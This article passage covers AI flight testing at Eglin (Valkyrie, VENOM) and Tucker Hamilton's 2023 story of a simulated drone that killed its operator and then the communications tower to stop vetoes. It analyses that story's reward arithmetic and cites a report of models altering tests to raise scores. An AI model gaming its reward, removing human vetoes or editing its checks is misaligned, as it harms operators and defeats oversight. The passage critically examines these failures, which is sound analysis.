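On 25 July 2023, five days after the first Osprey flight, an AI agent flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet made by Kratos, at Eglin. The Valkyrie is much larger than the Osprey, and the sortie lasted three hours. The Air Force Research Laboratory led the flight, and its Autonomous Air Combat Operations team built the agents, according to the laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023). An F-15E from Hamilton's 40th Flight Test Squadron flew in formation with the Valkyrie.

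The team trained its agents with deep reinforcement learning, as King explained in *AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing*, a report on a follow-up flight that August. In this method, a neural network flies a simulated aircraft and receives a score, called the reward, for how well it does. The training program then adjusts the network to make actions that led to high scores more likely, and repeats this a very large number of times.

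The laboratory put the simulation time at millions of hours, more than anyone could fly in real aircraft. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said an F-16 flight hour costs tens of thousands of dollars. Even at $10,000 an hour, a million hours would cost $10 billion and take a single jet 114 years of non-stop flying.

An agent trained in simulation may learn to exploit some feature of the simulator that is absent in real flight, so the team moved the agents towards the real aircraft in stages. They flew ten sorties on the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 that can imitate how other aircraft handle. It carries a crew as safety monitors, and its built-in limits let testers try immature software that may fly badly. The team also ran tests on the ground and hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect an aircraft's real equipment to a simulation. They can then feed data from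 real flights back into the simulation. Ross Elder, a test pilot, said that in 24 hours the team might train an agent millions of times on something they had seen only once or twice in reality.

Hamilton, as chief of AI Test and Operations, said the sortie had "proved out a multi-layer safety framework" and shown an agent solving a "tactically relevant" challenge problem in the air. Presumably, if one layer fails, another will catch the error, but the laboratory did not list the layers or say whether a watchdog like TACE was among them. According to King's account, which is a little more specific, the July flight demonstrated standard aviation tasks, navigation tasks and safety guardrails.

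The Air Force gave no further details of the tasks in the challenge problem, according to The War Zone's *XQ-58 Valkyrie Solves Air Combat ‘Challenge Problem’ While Under AI Control* (2023). Outsiders cannot tell how capable the agent was without knowing the problem, the standard for success or how often the guardrails were needed. The August flight is better evidence on air combat, because the agents flew the Valkyrie against simulated opponents, using simulated sensors and weapons.

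Hamilton also said the sortie would make it possible to develop agents whose skills could transfer immediately. The skills transfer to "other autonomy programs" in the laboratory's version of the quotation, but to "the CCA program", the Air Force's plan for drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, in Air Force Research Laboratory's *AI successfully pilots XQ-58 aircraft at Eglin* (2023). Somebody evidently edited his words, so the exact phrasing is weak evidence of what he meant. A single sortie could not have shown that skills transfer immediately to either.

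The sortie was the first flight of the laboratory's machine-learned agents on a Valkyrie. According to The War Zone, the Air Force's earlier advanced autonomy software, Skyborg, had already flown two other types of military drone, and software from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had also flown one of them.

A claim from 2026 puts Hamilton "in the cockpit" for a first of this kind. The Valkyrie has no cockpit, so he may have been in the F-15E beside it, a type he had flown as a test pilot, but the laboratory did not name the crew. King named Captain Tyler Brown as lead test aircrew for the August flight, and Brown talked about flying alongside the drone. Hamilton said on the January 2024 webcast that "we have to give it some space" while the Valkyrie manoeuvres. This suggests he had flown near it, but as a commander he could have learned the same thing from his crews.

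AI agents had also flown the X-62A with pilots aboard, but there is no known record of Hamilton on those flights. Without one, the claim should be at most that he may have flown alongside.

### From the VENOM plan to AI-flown F-16s

In February 2023, Eglin was also planning the Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model (VENOM), a project to modify F-16s so that AI agents could fly them. The X-62A is a single, unusual aircraft, whereas several ordinary F-16s would let testers fly agents more often and eventually in groups. A pilot in each cockpit could take over from the agent.

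The Air Force planned to modify six jets, and the first arrived at Eglin in 2024, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The last landed on 1 April 2025, when three were already being modified, as King (2025) reported in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*. The modifications included an automatic throttle, so that the agent could control thrust as well as the control surfaces. Meanwhile, engineers ran the agents through simulated fights faster than real time, first one against one and then two against two.

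Shephard's *USAF's F-16 to fly pilotless for first time in 2025* gave the Air Force's original target of 2025 for the first flight. Despite the title, these jets carry pilots. The modified F-16s began flying in June 2026, to check that they were still safe with the new equipment. In July an AI agent controlled one in the air for the first time, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. The pilot stayed in the cockpit to monitor the agent.

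DARPA (2026) credits the equipment to several contractors working under its Air Combat Evolution programme, which had earlier used an AI agent to fly the X-62A in a dogfight. The pilot flips a switch to change between human and AI control. The designers automated the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, which should make it easier to modify other F-16s.

Hamilton commanded the group that prepared to test the VENOM aircraft, and he promoted the project while it was still a plan. He left Eglin almost two years before the first aircraft flew. Terry Wilson of the Air Force Research Laboratory has been involved in the work for longer. He managed the team that built the Valkyrie's agents in 2023, and in 2026 he was deputy programme manager for VENOM.

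He holds the same position in DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which will use the VENOM jets to test several agents at once. The programme focuses on combat beyond visual range, where aircraft must act on incomplete information from their sensors. James Valpiani, who was managing the programme for DARPA at the time of the July flights, said that "many hard questions remain" about whether combat AI will perform well and be trustworthy in those conditions.

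## What Hamilton has said about AI, and the 2023 drone story

Hamilton had warned about the weaknesses of AI before the talk that made him known outside aviation. He has fairly consistently said that the armed forces have to adopt AI, but that it is easy to fool and its users need to understand and control what it does. He meant the drone story to illustrate the danger, but it became famous because he appeared to be describing something the Air Force had seen happen.

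### Interviews as director at MIT

Hamilton set out these views in 2022 in Defence IQ's *Interview with Director of the Department of the Airforce-Artificial Intelligence*, while he was still running the AI Accelerator. He called AI a tool "we must wield to transform our nations" and said that it would be "our downfall" if people handled it badly. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was …* later quoted these remarks.

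He also called AI "very brittle", meaning easy to trick or manipulate, and said that developers needed to make it more robust and learn more about why software makes particular decisions. The two aims are connected, because engineers can only fix a weakness reliably once they know what the program is responding to. A program trained to recognise missile launchers from photographs taken mostly in deserts, for example, may have learned to look for sand. It would then miss a launcher in a forest, and an enemy who discovered the weakness could exploit it.

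Engineers wrote Auto GCAS's rules by hand, so its testers avoided most of this difficulty. In a talk that IDGA advertised on an undated event page, Hamilton discussed the related question of how much people can trust AI.

### The London talk

Hamilton spoke about the benefits and hazards of more autonomous weapons at the Royal Aeronautical Society's Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. The summit had nearly 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates. Robinson and Bridgewater, who covered it for the Society, gave him a few paragraphs near the end of a long article, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" Skynet is the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

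According to their article, Hamilton warned that AI is easy to deceive, as he had in 2022, and added that it comes up with "highly unexpected strategies" for reaching its goals. He described a simulated drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final "go/no go" on each strike. The drone got points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes refused permission. They quoted him as saying, "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton concluded that nobody can discuss AI without discussing ethics.

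Nothing in the article marked the story as hypothetical. Robinson and Bridgewater called it a "simulated test" and quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation".

Extracts from the article began to circulate on Twitter. The story reached a much larger audience on the evening of Thursday 1 June through Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*. According to Channel 4, that piece drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines. Before Hamilton corrected himself, the Society had also told Vice that he was describing a simulated test.

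Details changed as other outlets retold the story. The communications tower became a "control tower" in the Fox headline. Robinson and Bridgewater had written that "one simulated test saw" a drone given this mission. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) said that Hamilton himself "saw a simulated test", which would make him an eyewitness. Some readers may have thought someone had died. At 8:37 that evening, Vice's editors put quotation marks around "Kills" to make clear that nobody had died.

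### The denial and the correction

Vice updated its article at 12:55 the next morning with a denial from the Air Force. Ann Stefanek, a spokesperson at the Pentagon, said the Department of the Air Force "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". She said it appeared Hamilton's comments were "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal".

By 7:30 that morning Vice had a second statement, from the Society. Hamilton had told the Society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to run it to see that this was "a plausible outcome". He also said it had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. The Society added a notice to its article the same day.

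Stefanek suggested that others had misread Hamilton, while Hamilton accepted that the mistake was his. Hamilton's explanation fits the quotations better, since "We trained the system" sounds like a report of real work unless the speaker has already said the story is hypothetical. People sometimes tell hypothetical stories in the first person, and Hamilton had used "we" loosely before, when he talked about Auto GCAS. But if he introduced the story as hypothetical, Robinson and Bridgewater missed it.

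The correction did not stop the original version from spreading. In *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*, Tuquero (2023) traced one copy to an Instagram video posted on 2 June, the day of the correction, which claimed the drone "had a mind of its own".

### Who doubted the correction

The War Zone questioned the Air Force's first denial, noting that a headquarters press office might not know about an obscure test at Eglin, especially one run entirely on computers. This was a reasonable doubt about Stefanek's statement, but it applies much less to Hamilton's, because he commanded Eglin's flight testing and was far more likely to know.

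*When AI goes rogue*, a post on the blog Jabberwocking, questioned Hamilton's account. He first said that people had trained an AI and got a surprising result, then said that there had been no training or simulation and that the result was so obvious nobody needed to test it. The blog called this "very peculiar". The two accounts do conflict, and Hamilton has not explained the discrepancy in detail. But the blog relied only on the two accounts and had no document or witness pointing to an actual simulation.

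Stratton and Kehrt, writing later for the military news site The War Horse, acknowledged that the Air Force had denied running the scenario, but noted that Hamilton's correction did not rule it out as a possibility. Hamilton himself had called the outcome plausible.

Full Fact acknowledged in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) that it could not check every simulation the Air Force and its partners had run. It found no evidence for this one, and could not find out where outside the military the thought experiment came from. Channel 4 went further and described the denial and the correction together as strong evidence that no such simulation took place.

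That seems right. Hamilton was the story's only source, and he withdrew it. Both he and the Air Force had reason to want the story forgotten, so their word alone doesn't settle the matter. But for the story to be true, somebody would also have had to build an unusual simulation, with an operator and a tower that the drone could attack, and with vetoes that stopped when it did. A team would have little reason to build that unless it was already studying this kind of failure, in which case the result would hardly have been a surprise.

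Hamilton's denial was also limited to testing weaponised AI "in this way". It did not rule out other uses of AI in simulated combat, and that August, AI agents flew the Valkyrie at Eglin against simulated opponents.

### The argument inside the story

The story's argument does not depend on whether anybody ran the simulation. Vice compared the story to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser" of 2003, an imaginary AI that pursues its only goal, making paperclips, so thoroughly that it removes anyone who gets in the way. Hamilton's version is easier to examine because the goal is a score, and a simple calculation shows how the score could go wrong.

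Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each missile site it destroys and nothing for anything else, and the operator vetoes half of the strikes. If the drone obeys, it averages 5 points per site. If it kills the operator first, nobody can veto a strike and it gets 10 points per site. A training method that favours high scores will therefore favour killing the operator if the drone ever tries it.

The trainers respond with a 20-point penalty for killing the operator. With one site left to attack, killing the operator and then attacking the site now scores 10 − 20 = −10, much worse than obeying. But the penalty does not apply to destroying the tower, which stops the vetoes just as well and still lets the drone earn the 10 points.

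The penalty is also weaker than it looks, because it applies only once, while killing the operator gains the drone an average of 5 extra points on every site. Over N sites, obeying scores 5N and killing the operator scores 10N − 20, which is higher when N is more than 4.

| What the drone does | 1 site | 4 sites | 10 sites |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Obeys every veto | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Kills the operator, no penalty | 10 | 40 | 100 |
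| Kills the operator, 20-point penalty | −10 | 20 | 80 |
| Destroys the tower | 10 | 40 | 100 |

So on a ten-site mission, the trainers would not even have fixed the original problem. Fixing it would take a penalty of more than 50 points, and even then the tower would be unprotected.

The result depends on the system being able to model the veto, or at least learn that vetoes stop after certain actions. A program that plans ahead might work this out. One that learns by trial and error would have to attack the operator or the tower during training, perhaps by accident, and then score better. It could not learn this if the simulation contained no operator to attack.

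To act on what it has learned, the drone must also be able to fire when the operator is silent. This is the weakest part of the story. If the drone needs a "go" to fire, killing the operator means it gets no more permissions and no more points, so it would do better to obey. The War Zone noticed the problem and asked whether the system was supposed to have rewritten its own rules during the mission.

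Finally, the calculation assumes that the drone gets nothing for obeying. If it also gets 10 points for holding fire after a veto, the drone earns 10 points per site by obeying and gains nothing by attacking the operator. The trainers would have to set this reward carefully, because at 15 points a veto would be worth more than a destroyed site, and the drone would do best by proposing targets that the operator was sure to refuse.

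Requiring a "go" for every strike is a better fix than the penalty, but it does not remove the incentive completely. The system would then score higher by getting more approvals, including by presenting a doubtful target as certain.

The War Zone also asked why the designers would subtract points for attacking friendly forces when they could block such attacks, for instance with a geofence, a fixed boundary like the one the watchdog enforced on the Osprey flights. A forbidden zone around the operator and the tower would be fairly easy to enforce because the Air Force knows where they are. But if silence still counted as permission, the drone could fly behind a hill and lose the radio signal without attacking anything.

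The story is therefore a sound warning about a badly designed score, but it is not evidence that a trained drone has behaved like this or is likely to. Hamilton's phrase "plausible outcome" is fair for a weapon that is allowed to fire unless somebody stops it, but much less fair for one that has to wait for approval.

Trained AI systems do exploit their scoring. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that several models raised their scores on programming tasks by altering the tests or the scoring code. This supports Hamilton's general concern, though cheating on a software test is very different from attacking an operator.

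### Later statements

Hamilton continued to speak about AI after the episode and sounded more optimistic. On the webcast of 16 January 2024, he said the Valkyrie "may do things differently than a human" and saw "a huge benefit" in this, because some of pilots' current methods may not be the most effective. In London he had presented AI's unexpected strategies as a danger. The two views are compatible, since training that searches widely can produce both better tactics and ways around the rules, and testers have to tell them apart.

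He also imagined flying a fighter with several drones carrying out missions around him. "The key, though, is we’ve got to get the human-machine teaming right", he said, adding that AI has "got to empower the decision-maker" (Demarest, 2024, *AI-enabled Valkyrie drone teases future of US Air Force fleet*). The drone story has a similar lesson, because the decision-maker in it had become an obstacle to the machine's score.

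Two weeks later, Airman Magazine released a 70-minute interview with him. Eddins introduced it by complaining that films and social media often show AI turning violently on its creators, but did not mention the drone story. According to the magazine's written summary, Hamilton called for ethical development, better workforce training and more cooperation between organisations, and expected rapid progress in language software and AI-enabled autonomy. The magazine used an AI program to write this summary, so it is weak evidence of his exact opinions.

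Hamilton's book *Unlocking the Last 20%* came out on 24 March 2026. It is mainly a self-help book, based on the idea that most people use about 80 percent of their potential, but one chapter deals with technology. In it, Hamilton argues for "critical trust", which the reviewer Demetris Papadimitropoulos describes as neither worshipping technology nor refusing to use it. Hamilton also warns that too many tools can paralyse people, and says a pencil is sometimes better than an algorithm. He criticises bureaucracies that put process ahead of the mission, and wants people to use their own judgment again.

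Another chapter has a story from his time on the MC-12, in which an aircrew mistook a flash for mortar fire and nearly directed an attack on a civilian. An intelligence analyst on the ground replayed the video and corrected them, which prevented a death. This is a better argument for keeping a human veto over weapons than the drone story, because Hamilton presents it as something that happened.

Around the time of the book's release, Davies interviewed Hamilton in *Will AI Replace Fighter Pilots*, an episode of the podcast *10 Percent True*. Topics included the difference between autonomy and AI, ethical limits, keeping AI out of nuclear decisions, and whether automation will erode pilots' skills. Hamilton may also have returned to the drone story. One chapter of the episode, almost eight minutes long, is titled "Thought Exercise Presentation", but this could be a different exercise, since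 the next chapter is about making sure an AI drone doesn't hit a bus.

### Retirement and current work

Hamilton has retired from the Air Force. His publisher calls him only a "former" officer, but The Fighter Pilot Podcast, which he now hosts, describes him as a retired colonel with more than 20 years of service. This fits his commission in 2002. The biography gives no retirement date. He was still serving in January 2024 and probably retired after handing over his command at Eglin that July.

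He now advises technology companies that work on AI, autonomy and national security, and chairs the advisory board of Gravity Industries, which makes jet suits. He also founded STEM-ED, a charity that runs an aerospace robotics competition for students. His advisory work gives him a commercial interest in the military's use of AI, which he recommends, although he held much the same views while serving in the Air Force.

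The podcast biography also helps clarify two uncertain claims about his career. According to the biography, he took part at Test Pilot School in the initial testing of the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, which is meant to stop aircraft from hitting each other. That system's similar name may explain why people credit him with developing Auto GCAS for the F-16. The phrase "largest flight test organization" in the biography refers to the F-35 Integrated Test Force, not his group at Eglin.

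The biography places him "on the wing" of a high-performance drone when an AI agent first took control of one, so he was probably in the F-15E that accompanied the Valkyrie in July 2023. The biography is not reliable on every detail, though. It puts his MIT post after his command at Eglin, but he went to MIT first.
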